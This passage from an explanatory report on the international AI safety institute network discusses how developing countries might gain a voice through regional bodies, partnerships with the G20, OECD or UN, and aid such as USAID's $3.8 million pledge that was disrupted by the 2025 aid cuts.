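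Kenya would not necessarily have to give up its seat if a body representing its region joined, since the members have already accepted both France and the EU. Singapore could likewise remain a member if the new ASEAN safety network joined, though that network has no seat either.

### Partnerships with other bodies

CSIS suggested partnerships with larger organisations, such as GPAI, the OECD and the Group of 20 (G20), to reach countries that lacked the expertise to join. The choice of partner matters a lot because the OECD's members are mostly rich, while the G20 includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, as well as the African Union. A partnership with the G20 would therefore bring in most of the large developing economies without a seat, though not Pakistan or Bangladesh.

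Adan and colleagues also suggested that the network work with the UN. It could, for example, offer technical knowledge and speed to the UN's scientific panel and gain legitimacy from a body that represents nearly every country. Representatives of such bodies could also become observers in the network. This would partly answer Pakistan's objection, because governments that had not run the tests could still discuss the results at the UN. However, they would join the discussion only after the testers had decided what to measure.

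Some informal links exist. Malhotra told the Geneva meeting that Britain coordinates the network and provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so some of the same officials may work on both. But she did not announce a formal partnership with the UN, and the network's public accounts of its meetings do not mention one with the G20 or the OECD.

### Aid in place of a seat

In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced $3.8 million from USAID for the agency's partner countries. This was about a third of the funding the hosts presented in San Francisco, and the only part they specifically directed to those countries. Kenya was both a USAID partner and a member of the network, so some of the money could have gone to a member.

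The offer was weaker than it looked. USAID's contribution was for a single financial year, which ended in September 2025, while South Korea promised its contribution for four years and Australia described its own as annual. Designating money is also only an early step, after which an agency still has to choose projects, sign agreements and pay the people who will do the work.

On 20 January 2025, two months after the announcement, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. His administration then cancelled most of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July, before the financial year ended, the State Department took over what was left. It is unclear whether any of the $3.8 million had reached a partner country by then, or whether the State Department kept any of the planned work.

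Britain has also offered help outside the network. Malhotra said in Geneva that its AI for Development programme was supporting 13 AI laboratories and aimed to build tools in more than 40 African languages. The programme could eventually produce people who can test models, but she presented it mainly as a way for countries to develop AI for their own needs.

Aid of this kind can help a testing team more than network membership can, because it can pay for salaries and computing power, but it depends on the donor's budget and politics. Kenya was still a member in July 2026, a year after USAID stopped running aid programmes.
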